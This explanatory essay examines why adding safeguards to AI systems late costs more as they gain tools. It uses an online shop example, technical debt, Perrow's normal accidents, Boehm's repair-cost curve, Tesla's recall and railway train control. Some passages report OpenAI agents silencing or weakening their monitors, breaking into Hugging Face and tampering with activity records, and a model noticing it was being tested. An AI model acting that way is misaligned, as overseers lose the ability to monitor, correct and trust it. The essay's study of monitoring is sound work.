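Tests drawn from real work are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past Codex tasks with Astra and Sol, using another model to imitate the tools. Its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. When OpenAI showed a model a real record and an Astra replay and asked which was real, it chose the replay 42.6% of the time. If the replays were indistinguishable from real records, that figure would be 50%. Astra's reasoning still mentioned a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original records. The shop could test a new assistant on old chats in the same way, but an order number that changed between two simulated replies might reveal the test.

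### Working without a full explanation

A safeguard can be useful without explaining the model. Activation probes already help filter requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They also don't depend on what the model writes, which makes them more attractive as written reasoning becomes less informative. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to monitoring written reasoning.

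Other interpretability tools could help to check a repair. After fine-tuning a model, a developer could measure whether the pattern linked to villains had become more active, which might reveal a broad change that tests of the repaired behaviour would miss. In November 2026, OpenAI gave Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of models, access for an outside assessment. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's work will focus on monitoring and debugging training runs.

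These tools detect what researchers have trained them to detect or have managed to label, so they may miss unfamiliar misbehaviour. A probe meant to detect an intention may instead respond to the subject being discussed, so it needs testing on harmless examples about the same subject.

Limits on an agent's permissions don't require anyone to understand how the model works. The shop's rule that refunds go only to the original card holds whether the assistant was deceived, mistaken or deliberately helping a thief. These limits can't catch bad work that stays within them, such as bad advice to a customer. They can also fail, and OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. OpenAI still depends heavily on sandboxes during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment".

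OpenAI took the same approach to the agents that weakened their monitors, responding with measures that don't depend on finding out why the agents did it. It changed the automatic reviewer of its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require evidence that each kind of work is adequately monitored, and to automatically shut down any work that doesn't meet this requirement.

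## Why does the cost rise with complexity?

The cost of a retrofit includes both building the safeguard and finding out how it affects everything connected to it. The second part grows as an AI system gains tools, data sources and users. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), an early account of the problem from Google, described how hard it is to maintain machine-learning products.

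The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor of "technical debt" in 1992 to describe the later costs of building software quickly. Sculley and colleagues argue that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary software, plus others that are harder to see because the systems' behaviour depends on data as well as code. They argue from experience, give no cost figures, and concede that technical debt has no strict measure.

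### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues call their main principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs together, so a change to one can alter how much the others matter. They were writing about older prediction systems, but changing a chatbot's prompt has much the same effect. If the online shop tells its support assistant to be more careful with refunds, the assistant may also become reluctant to offer discounts or send replacements, because nothing in the model keeps these subjects apart. The shop would have to retest all three after changing one line of the prompt.

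Thresholds have the same weakness. If the shop blocks messages that score above 0.35 on a fraud classifier, and an update to the classifier moves typical harmless messages from 0.2 to 0.4, the filter will start blocking ordinary customers even though nobody changed the threshold.

Quick repairs can make later ones harder. Sculley and colleagues describe a "correction cascade", in which engineers train a small model to correct an existing model's output, then another to correct the result. The shop might add a second model that removes unauthorised promises from the assistant's replies, and a third that restores apologies the second wrongly deletes. If the supplier then fixes the original fault, the second model may start altering replies that were already right. Eventually, improving any single part can make the whole system worse. Many retrofits can have this problem because they also correct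 a model from outside.

### Unknown users and tangled data

Other software may depend on a model's output without the model's owner knowing. Sculley and colleagues call such software an undeclared consumer. Suppose the shop's assistant labels every chat by subject, and the finance team uses the number of "refund" labels to predict next month's payments. The shop then adds a filter that ends suspicious chats before the assistant labels them. The finance forecast falls, although the shop owes its customers as much as before. An owner who hasn't restricted access to the labels may learn who uses them only when something breaks.

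Data can also reach a model by a long and badly documented route, which Sculley and colleagues call a pipeline jungle. The assistant's order data might come from the payment database, a nightly copy of the warehouse records and a spreadsheet of damaged goods. If the shop adds a refund check that reads the nightly copy, the check could approve a second refund for an order refunded that morning. Testing the check by itself wouldn't reveal this, so the shop would have to test the whole route. Tools that trace data dependencies are much less common than tools that trace code dependencies.

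### Counting the interactions

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of tools. With *n* tools there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ combinations, including the one with no tools.

| | 4 tools | 12 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of tools | 6 | 66 |
| Possible combinations | 16 | 4,096 |
| Possible sequences of five calls | 1,024 | 248,832 |

The shop now has three times as many tools, but 11 times as many pairs of tools and 256 times as many combinations. At ten minutes per test, testing every pair would take 11 hours, and testing every combination would take about 683 hours, or 17 working weeks.

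These counts overstate the work. Some pairs, such as checking stock and closing a ticket, are unlikely to cause trouble together, and one test can cover many pairs. For 12 tools, seven well-chosen tests are enough to cover all four on/off combinations of every pair. But such tests ignore the order of events, which often matters. An address change followed by a refund may be a sign of fraud, while a refund followed by an address change may mean only that the customer has moved house.

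Knowing which combinations to worry about is the difficult part. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly when an AI system's abilities depend on its tools and the other systems it affects.

### Stacking filters

Extra filters have a cost even when each one is accurate. Suppose the shop uses five, each of which wrongly refuses 1% of honest customers. If their mistakes are independent, the share of honest customers whom at least one filter refuses is

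1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Suppose also that each filter misses 20% of fraud attempts, again independently.

| Number of filters | Share of fraud that gets through | Share of honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.032% | 4.9% |

The second filter is probably worth having, but the fifth is not. With 10 fraud attempts and 990 honest chats a day, the fifth filter would stop one more fraud about every 78 days and turn away nine or ten more honest customers every day.

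If all five filters make the same mistakes, they refuse only 1% of honest customers but still miss 20% of the fraud. Real filters probably fall in between. Sculley and colleagues point out that combining models often works because the models make different errors, so improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors overlap more with the others'. The shop would therefore need to retest all its filters together after retraining any of them.

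### Long runs

A monitor that checks every step of an agent's work has a new chance of a false alarm each time. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless 500-step runs that it flags at least once is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

For a ten-step run, the chance of a false alarm is only 1%. To keep it at 1% for 500 steps, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one step in 50,000. In practice, false alarms often cluster because an agent repeats the same unusual but harmless action, so the monitor would flag fewer runs, with several alarms in each.

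Longer tasks can also make forbidden behavior easier to detect. If a monitor has a 20% chance of detecting each forbidden step, and an agent takes ten of them, the monitor has an 89% chance of detecting at least one. The extra length helps much less when no single step looks wrong.

An agent's scope can also grow slowly as it gains tools. The Indian Express quotes Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, warning that an agent may end up doing far more than anyone originally approved. The shop might let its assistant send emails to confirm deliveries, and later let it read attachments and apply discounts. Each addition seems reasonable, but if nobody reviews the three together, the assistant could email a discount code to anyone who sends in a convincing photo of a broken plate.

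Arora also says that a monitor can only be as good as the boundary it checks against. If the shop never wrote down what the assistant was for, it has nothing to compare the current permissions with. A monitor could still flag some warning signs, such as an agent that is refused access and immediately tries another way in, but deciding whether the agent should have had access at all requires a written rule.

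### Several agents at once

Agents that each follow their own rules can still cause harm together. Suppose one of the shop's agents handles refunds and another handles replacements. A customer reports a lost parcel to both, and receives €150 from one and a new pair of shoes from the other. A monitor that reads only one agent's trajectory would find nothing unusual. The shop needs a check that compares what both agents did for the same order.

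Monitoring gets harder as the number of agents grows. According to Arora, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in, which makes roughly 245,000 possible pairs. No one could have examined every pair, but the agents exchanged messages through a shared service, so a monitor on that service could have observed many of them at once. The agents' own records were less reliable. Arora says the investigation found that roughly one agent in five had tried to tamper with its activity records.

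Some interactions cross company boundaries. If the shop's agent negotiates a delivery with a courier's agent, half the evidence may be on the courier's computers. Arora says good tools for monitoring such exchanges don't yet exist.

Searching records from large numbers of agents after an incident can also be expensive, even when the company has kept those records. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of data from recent agent incidents. OpenAI is one of the largest AI companies and is investigating many incidents, so this figure doesn't indicate what the shop would pay.

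### Why testing each part is not enough

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) examined 262 papers related to the testing and oversight of agents. It concludes that tests of individual parts can't show that the whole agent is safe, because failures often arise between its planner, memory, tools and users. In one example close to the shop's situation, a support agent uses different refund procedures for equivalent complaints. Each procedure may work correctly, but customers with the same problem get different results.

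Ordinary software has interactions too, but Mirto and colleagues identify three properties that make agents harder to test. An agent has too many possible courses of action for anyone to list. Its parts communicate partly in everyday language, whose meaning can change without causing an error message. It may also have a memory, so the same request can lead to different actions at different times.

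Test results therefore go out of date. If the shop's courier starts using "delivered" to mean that a parcel has reached a collection point, the assistant may refuse refunds to people who don't have their parcels yet. Every earlier test would still show a pass. Mirto and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes invalidate earlier evidence and how much retesting each one requires.

Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. Of the 262 papers, only 14 focus mainly on whether evidence about an agent stays valid over time, while 105 focus on how well agents behave during tasks. Another 47 focus mainly on groups of agents, and most of those rely on benchmarks. A single reviewer chose which papers to include, and the counts don't measure their quality.

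The shop can still use older methods, such as testing the refund tool alone, making the courier's software return errors on purpose, and recording every change of model or tool. Mirto and colleagues find these methods useful within their limits, but developers also need to test complete runs.

### A simple cost formula

A rough formula for the work of a retrofit is

cost = *F* + *a* × *n* + *b* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

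Here *F* is the fixed work, such as writing a policy and building a monitor, *a* is the work of connecting each of the *n* tools, and *b* is the work of checking each pair of tools. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real projects. Suppose *F* is 40 hours, *a* is 5 hours and *b* is half an hour.

| Number of tools | Fixed work | Connections | Pairs | Total hours | Hours per tool |
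|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 3 | 63 | 15.8 |
| 12 | 40 | 60 | 33 | 133 | 11.1 |
| 30 | 40 | 150 | 217.5 | 407.5 | 13.6 |

Tripling the number of tools from 4 to 12 only doubles the total, and the cost per tool falls because the fixed work is spread over more tools. Above 21 tools, pairs take more work than connections, and from 27 tools they take more than everything else combined. In general, pairs take more work than connections when *n* is greater than 1 + 2*a*/*b*.

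So even when interactions matter, the cost of a retrofit may rise more slowly than the number of tools for some time. The turning point depends on *b*, which nobody has measured for AI agents. If only one pair in ten needed checking, the average value of *b* would fall to 0.05 hours, and checking pairs would not take more time than connecting tools until the shop had more than 201 tools. If dangerous behaviour could arise from any combination of tools, the formula's estimate would be far too low.

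### When safety devices cause accidents

The shop's safeguards are also parts of the system. If the shop adds five safeguards to its 12 tools, the system grows from 12 parts to 17, and from 66 pairs of parts to 136. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued that safety devices can therefore create new kinds of accident.

Perrow developed the argument after March 1979, when much of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) describes a relief valve that stuck open. After an earlier failure of the valve, the plant had added a control room indicator that showed whether the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed. During the accident, the indicator misled the operators into thinking the valve had closed. So many alarms were sounding that the operators had to turn some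 off.

The indicator was a cheap retrofit. A similar mistake is easy to make with an agent. If the shop's dashboard shows that someone has sent a stop command, staff may assume that the assistant has stopped.

Even the lesson from the accident needed correcting. Operators had reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, so new instructions placed more emphasis on keeping it running. Several months later, those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and Perrow reports that the industry went back to instructions closer to the old ones.

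Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. The other is tight coupling, meaning that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he describes them as rare and says that failures of single components cause far more accidents.

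AI safeguards that were each sensible on their own have already interacted badly. Two of OpenAI's coding agents silenced a monitor's alerts after a ban on posting messages seemed to conflict with the monitor's job of sending them.

People may also react to safeguards in ways that weaken them. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan studied proposals to add guards at American nuclear sites after the September 2001 attacks. He described three ways this could reduce security. One fault might defeat several guards at once, each guard might rely on the others, and managers might take more risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three. If Sagan is right, extra guards can still help, but their number is a poor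 measure of security.

The shop could make all three mistakes. It could build five filters on the same model, so one jailbreak would defeat them all. Staff could approve refunds unread because the filters had already passed them. The manager could raise the refund limit to €1,000 because there were now so many checks.

### Replies to Perrow

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), three safety engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology accept much of Perrow's argument. They repeat his example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of metal added as a safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant. But they object that Perrow considers only one way to improve safety, which is redundancy (backup parts and duplicate safeguards). Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts,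 and these changes often reduce complexity.

For an AI system, the equivalent is to remove tools. If the shop takes away the assistant's ability to send emails, it has 11 fewer pairs to check and needs no email filter.

Dulac and colleagues also argue that engineers can limit the damage from accidents without predicting every one. A ship carries lifeboats even though nobody knows what might sink it. Similarly, the shop can cap hourly refunds without knowing how the next thief will deceive the assistant.

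Another group of researchers argued that some organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, run dangerous and complex systems with very few accidents through training, backup measures and learning from mistakes. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are simpler and more loosely coupled than the researchers assumed. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how aircraft pass between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to allow time to correct errors. On this reading, the good safety record supports Perrow's view that complexity and tight coupling cause accidents, but weakens his pessimism about preventing them.

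In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) himself recommends dividing systems into modules, because they stop a failure from spreading and let engineers test each one without testing the whole system. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how often such redesign is possible. It is hard to settle with evidence, partly because both schools leave key concepts ambiguous, as Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015) complain in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

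For retrofits, Perrow's argument is a good reason to doubt that adding a sixth filter will help. It counts much less against a spending limit, and not at all against removing access that an agent doesn't need.

### One gateway for every action

A gateway is a single program that all of an agent's actions must pass through. It makes new safeguards cheaper because the developer can add each one in one place. If the shop has three assistants that connect directly to the same 12 tools, it has 36 connections to protect. With a gateway it has 15, three from the assistants and 12 to the tools. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend that engineers working on ordinary machine learning put unfamiliar software packages behind a common interface, so that they can replace them more easily.

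The gateway reduces the number of connections but not the number of ways actions can combine. Someone still has to decide that an address change followed by a refund is suspicious. But both actions pass through the gateway, so the shop can enforce the rule there.

An owner can often add a gateway late, as OpenAI did with Control Room, a related design. The shop could first set the gateway only to record actions, then turn on blocking one tool at a time. Finally, it would change the tools' passwords so that they accepted requests only from the gateway. Any forgotten program still using the old passwords would then stop working, which is inconvenient but shows the shop that the program was using its tools.

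Adding a gateway to a system already in use is harder when the supplier runs some of the tools on its own computers, because those tools' actions may never pass through the shop's gateway. A gateway also makes all the assistants depend on one program. If it fails, the shop must either stop them all or let them act without checks. In Perrow's terms, the gateway makes the system simpler but more tightly coupled.

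### Separating the parts

Separating the tools reduces the number of interactions to check. Suppose the shop divides its 12 tools into three groups of four, gives each group to a different agent, and strictly limits what the agents can pass to each other. Each group has six pairs of tools, for a total of 18, and there are three links between groups, so the shop has 21 interactions to check instead of 66. If a link takes as long to check as a pair, this saves 22.5 hours under the cost formula. With 30 tools in six groups of five, the shop would have 75 interactions to check instead of 435 and would save 180 hours. These savings don't account for the work of separating the tools.

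They also depend on how strict the limits are. If the agents can send each other free text, a thief's instructions could travel from one to the next, so the agent that reads customers' messages should pass on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. This closes one route for manipulation but makes the assistant less flexible, because an unusual problem may not fit any of the listed reasons.

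The shop can add some separation at any time. It can remove permissions in an afternoon if its tools support it. Separating agents that share a memory or database takes much longer, because the shop first has to find everything that depends on the shared data. Air traffic control shows that such a change is still possible in a working system. According to Perrow's encyclopedia entry, air traffic control was more tightly coupled until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible.

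Physical equipment can be harder to retrofit than software. In 1973, the US Atomic Energy Commission decided that existing nuclear plants, and those it would license over the next four years, did not need a backup emergency shutdown system. Perrow writes that the reason was cost. Changing software doesn't require breaking open concrete, so this example probably overstates the difficulty for AI systems.

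### One monitor for many products

A company with several AI products can share one monitor between them. If the monitor takes 200 hours to build and 20 hours to connect to each product, covering ten products takes 400 hours. Ten separate monitors would take 2,000 hours to build, before any time spent connecting them.

Sharing spreads the cost of development but not the computation. OpenAI's overhead of roughly 20% applies to the monitored work, so doubling that work roughly doubles the monitoring. Better design can reduce the overhead, as it did when a new design cut the computation for Anthropic's filters by more than 95%.

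A shared monitor is fairly easy to add late if the products already store their trajectories, because the company can convert the records to a common format without changing the agents. The company still has to write rules and test thresholds for each product, since ten refunds in an hour may be normal for the shop's support assistant but alarming for an assistant that recommends shoes. Sharing a monitor also creates the risk of the common fault that Sagan warned about. If an agent finds a way past the monitor in one product, the same method may work in all ten, so the most dangerous actions should also have a fixed limit that doesn't depend on the monitor.

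## Does waiting make a retrofit dearer?

An AI system costs more to retrofit as it gains tools, users and connections. Most products grow as they age, so this is easy to confuse with the claim, often made, that the same repair costs more the longer its owner puts it off. If the online shop had kept its text-only chatbot for three years, a filter on its replies might have cost no more in the third year than in the first.

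### AI safety debt

Wallich and Douglas (2026), who proposed the containability test, use the term "AI safety debt" for the cost of closing the gaps between the safeguards a system has and those its safety claims require. The term adapts the idea of technical debt, and they distinguish principal, interest and exposure.

For the shop, the principal is what it would pay today to build the missing check on refunds. The interest is the extra cost that accumulates until the check is built, such as staff hours spent correcting wrong refunds, plus any rise in the price of building it. The exposure is the harm that could happen in the meantime, such as a thief collecting refunds all night.

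The shop doesn't know how much waiting will add to the cost of a retrofit. Waiting could even lower part of the cost, if filters get cheaper faster than the shop's system gets more complicated.

Under this definition, the debt also depends on what the owner claims. If the shop's website promises that the assistant never pays a refund to the wrong person, the shop has a great deal of work to do. Deleting that promise shrinks the debt, although a thief can still take just as much money. A low debt is therefore reassuring only if the claims are ambitious enough, which is a good reason to record exposure separately.

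Wallich and Douglas think this debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt, and some evidence supports them. Engineers often can't locate the fault inside a model, a repair can change behaviour in unrelated areas, and a new model or tool can make old test results worthless. The debt may also harm different people. Untidy code mostly makes work for the programmer's colleagues, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test that OpenAI had left unmonitored.

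Some of the extra work in a late retrofit comes from people forgetting why the system was built as it was. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) links particular kinds of technical debt to particular hazards. One kind is documentation debt, where missing records leave outsiders unable to understand a system's design choices and the model's logic. If the developer who let the shop's assistant apply discounts has left without recording why, whoever adds a limit will have to work it out again. This extra work can grow over time even if nobody changes the system.

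### Two debt cards

Wallich and Douglas use two debt cards to show how the debt changes when a chatbot becomes an agent. The table shows the same change for the shop, using invented figures. The principal comes from the earlier cost formula and includes only the fixed work for the chatbot.

| | Text-only chatbot | Agent with 12 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Safety claim | It doesn't reveal one customer's details to another | The same, and it pays refunds only to customers who are owed them |
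| Safeguards in place | Instructions in the system prompt | The same instructions |
| Missing safeguards | A filter on replies | A filter on replies, checks on the tools, a spending limit and a stop control |
| Principal | 40 hours | 133 hours |
| Interest | 2 hours a month correcting wrong answers | 15 hours a month tracing wrong refunds and cancellations |
| Exposure | Leaked addresses | Leaked addresses, and up to €4,000 an hour in stolen refunds |

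The work needed for the retrofit more than tripled when the shop connected the tools, from 40 hours the day before to 133 hours the day after. The increase came from connecting the tools, not from delay. Most of the 133 hours of work would have been necessary whenever the shop did it. If building the checks together with the tools would have taken 110 hours, acting late added 23.

After a year, the shop's staff have spent 180 hours tracing mistakes, which is more time than the retrofit would have taken. The shop has lost a lot by waiting, even if the price of the retrofit hasn't changed.

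The exposure to theft changes most. A thief who works undisturbed for one nine-hour night at €4,000 an hour takes €36,000, which is more than any saving on the refund check could offset.

### The curve of rising repair costs

The belief that late repairs cost more is much older than modern AI. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, published the best-known evidence for it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He plotted the cost of fixing a fault against the project stage at which engineers fixed it. In large projects, the cost rose about a hundredfold from the first stage, when engineers write down the requirements, to the last. It rose much less in small projects.

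McConnell explains the usual reasoning in *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001). A mistake in one sentence of a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of wrong code, along with wrong tests and manual pages. If someone catches the mistake early, only the sentence needs correcting. McConnell also reports a higher estimate, from Boehm and Philip Papaccio in 1988, that faults in requirements could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once the software was in use.

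*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) re-examines the evidence for Boehm's large-project curve. The curve drew on work at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when programmers still used punched cards. The underlying data points were never available for others to analyse, and in two of the sources it is unclear whether "cost" meant working time or money.

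Boehm later qualified the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), he and Victor Basili wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as fixing it during requirements and design. They said they added "often" because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was nearer 5 to 1. They also wrote that good architecture could lower the ratio in large, critical systems by keeping most fixes inside small modules, and gave a system with a million lines of code as an example. According to Menzies and colleagues, design changes in that system took only about twice as much effort as changes to the code and tests.

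### Where the "100 times" figure came from

Another version of the figure has a weaker source. A widely used textbook by Roger Pressman gives the cost of correcting an error as 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Many later writers credit these numbers to a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute".

Laurent Bossavit investigates the evidence behind common beliefs about software. In his online research note *Rubric*, he traced Pressman's citation to a set of course notes from 1981. The institute was a training programme for IBM employees, not a research body. If the notes drew on real project data, the data dated from 1981 at the latest and possibly from the 1960s.

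Hillel Wayne, a software writer, concludes in the newsletter Computer Things (2021) that the IBM study "doesn't exist" and that, as far as anybody knows, someone made up the chart. Bossavit's note supports the slightly milder conclusion that the numbers appeared in teaching material and nobody has found a study that produced them.

Repetition made the evidence look stronger than it was. Menzies and colleagues examined a table in a 2004 NASA paper that listed nine sources for rising repair costs. Only Boehm's book used data from several real projects. Four of the other sources were fictitious examples, and one was a pen-and-paper exercise.

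Some better evidence exists. Menzies and colleagues found nine reports based on real projects, though most were old and few had data that others could check. A 1995 report from the telecommunications company Nortel covers the case closest to a retrofit. It found that the cost of repairing software rose exponentially between system testing and use by customers. By contrast, NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain noncritical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

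### A study of 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in newer data. They studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, medical devices and web applications. Developers had logged their work to the minute, noting the stages at which they introduced and removed each fault. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of faults it removed. The table gives the median times.

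| Stage that introduced the fault | Removed in the first review | Removed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

Most of these differences were too small or too uncertain to separate from chance. Statistical tests showed a clear increase in only one case, and even that was only threefold. Planning faults took 8 minutes to fix in the first review and 24 minutes during tests of individual program units. The slowest repairs rose more than the typical ones. For faults in requirements, 90% of repairs took no more than 42 minutes in the first review and no more than 126 minutes in system testing.

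The result is strong evidence against a universal hundredfold rise in cost, but weaker evidence against a modest one. Menzies and colleagues used a strict definition of the effect, requiring the cost at a late stage to exceed the combined cost at all earlier stages. They also didn't account for the severity of faults, so hundreds of spelling mistakes could hide a few ruinous design errors.

The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, a disciplined method that emphasises early reviews. Less disciplined projects might have shown a larger rise. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed the method.

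The biggest limit here is that the data stop before delivery, and a retrofit happens after it. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep cost increases well before delivery, so a strong effect should have appeared in their own data too. That is a fair answer to Boehm's curve, but it can't show whether software costs more to change after people have used it for three years.

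Later analysis has not supported the large ratios. *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, an article from the programmers' association ACCU, looks at repair times for 7,000 faults and dismisses claims that costs rise by orders of magnitude as "hand waving". It also points out that finding a fault early can cost more than finding it late, because people who won't read a long requirements document may happily try out a working program.

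Wayne scorns the IBM figure, but he tentatively thinks that some faults do cost more to fix when they are found late. He cites research by Dewayne Perry, who found that the faults that took six days or longer to fix included unwanted interactions between features and poor performance of the whole system. Engineers can often catch these more easily in a design than in finished code. This would reconcile much of the evidence, since most faults could cost about the same to fix early or late while a few design faults become very expensive.

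### How much carries over to AI

Boehm and Menzies both measured the correction of faults, where software fails to do what its designers intended. A retrofit usually adds something the designers never intended to include, so it is closer to a new requirement that arrives after delivery. Its cost depends on how well the existing design can accommodate it.

Some retrofits should therefore cost hardly any more when added late. A filter on a chatbot's replies attaches at one point, so it can be added with little knowledge of how the rest was built. A check on refunds is also simple if all refunds already pass through one program. Good architecture lowered the ratio in Boehm and Basili's large systems for the same reason.

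Other retrofits look more like Perry's expensive faults. Separating assistants that share a memory, for example, means changing the design of the whole system.

The training experiments by Korbak and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues suggest that some late changes inside a model are weaker than early ones, but they don't show that a released model gets harder to change with age. A file that a company released in January is just as easy to retrain in December, or easier if tools have improved.

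To measure the effect of waiting properly, researchers would need to add the same safeguard to similar systems of different ages, then record the hours and computation the work took and the faults that followed. They would also need to separate the effect of age from that of growth, perhaps by comparing an old system that had stayed small with a young one that had grown quickly. No known published study of AI systems has done this, so the best available evidence comes from individual retrofits in other fields.

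### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's recall of December 2023 added safeguards to Autopilot, which about two million drivers already had. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. Tesla began offering automatic steering in 2015. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation into crashes involving Autopilot.

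The Washington Times (2024) reports that the investigation reviewed 956 crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume*, which ended the investigation in April 2024, concludes that Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient in some circumstances. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part.

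Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023. The company disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings (Electrek, 2024). According to the recall report, quoted by Teslarati, the update made visual alerts more prominent and made automatic steering simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks when drivers used the feature away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to automatic steering.

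According to the report, these additions would depend on the hardware in each car. Tesla could update the software wirelessly but could not add a camera that way. Cars with a camera facing the driver can check where the driver is looking, while some older ones have to rely mainly on the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel.

PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA tested Tesla's updated and older software with the camera obscured and found no difference in when driver warnings began. On that measure, the new safeguard added nothing. The shop would have a similar problem if it bought a better fraud monitor but its payment system had never recorded who received each refund.

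Nearly all the recalled cars received the update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025) lists 1,917,593 updated cars by July 2024, or 94% of the 2,031,220 recalled. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) gives a total of 2,007,492 by January 2026, or nearly 99%.

It is less clear whether the update worked. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars. It notes that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, and NHTSA wanted to know why they were not part of the recall.

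Twenty crashes can't show that the update failed, because NHTSA's summary doesn't give the distance the updated cars had travelled on Autopilot, or how many crashes the old software would have had over the same distance. More than two years later, NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a decision closing the review.

NHTSA has accepted wireless repairs in a less dangerous case. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the agency closed an investigation in April 2026 into a feature that moves a parked car by remote control, after Tesla had improved how the software detected obstacles and blocked cameras. The known accidents had happened at low speed and injured nobody. The agency reserved the right to act again.

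Tesla's 2023 recall offers little evidence that waiting made the retrofit more expensive. NHTSA's recall records include the number of cars and crashes but not the engineering hours, and Tesla could still use the same wireless channel it had years earlier. But while it waited, Tesla kept selling cars whose hardware limited what a later update could do.

### Positive Train Control

American railways had to retrofit physical equipment to add Positive Train Control (PTC), which automatically stops a train if the crew is about to cause a collision or take a curve too fast. It works much like a circuit breaker for a driver's mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, had recommended this kind of protection since 1970.

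Congress required positive train control only in 2008, after a collision in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles killed 25 people. The law covered about 60,000 miles of track and set a deadline of 31 December 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* cites a Federal Railroad Administration estimate that the total cost would be about $14 billion, or roughly $233,000 a mile. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University puts the expected cost at more than $12.5 billion.

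Nearly all the railways added the new components to their existing infrastructure, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. By 2015, 20 of the 29 railways in GAO's *Positive Train Control* expected to finish one to five years late. A railway that finished its own tracks could also have to wait for others, because trains from several companies often share a line.

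Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. Insurance Journal (2018) reported early that year that the system was operating on 45% of the track owned by freight railways and 24% of that owned by passenger railways. In September, GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2018) found that about half of the 40 railways involved were still installing equipment. The Federal Railroad Administration announced in December 2020 that PTC was working on all the required track, 12 years after the law and five years after the first deadline.

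The delay did measurable harm. Route Fifty's *Decade-Old Rail Safety Measure Will Take Longer to Implement* (2018) reports the NTSB's figures for the first ten years after the law. Human error caused 22 serious train accidents, which killed 29 people, injured more than 500 and did $190 million of damage. The NTSB said PTC could have prevented several recent accidents, including fatal ones in South Carolina and Washington State, though it may not have prevented all 22.

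These losses look small compared with the cost of the retrofit. At $10 million per life, about the value US transport officials used at the time, the deaths and damage come to $480 million, or about 3% of the retrofit's $14 billion cost. This leaves out the injuries. Ten years of losses also understate the benefit of PTC, which will prevent accidents for decades, but the comparison explains why railways resisted it.

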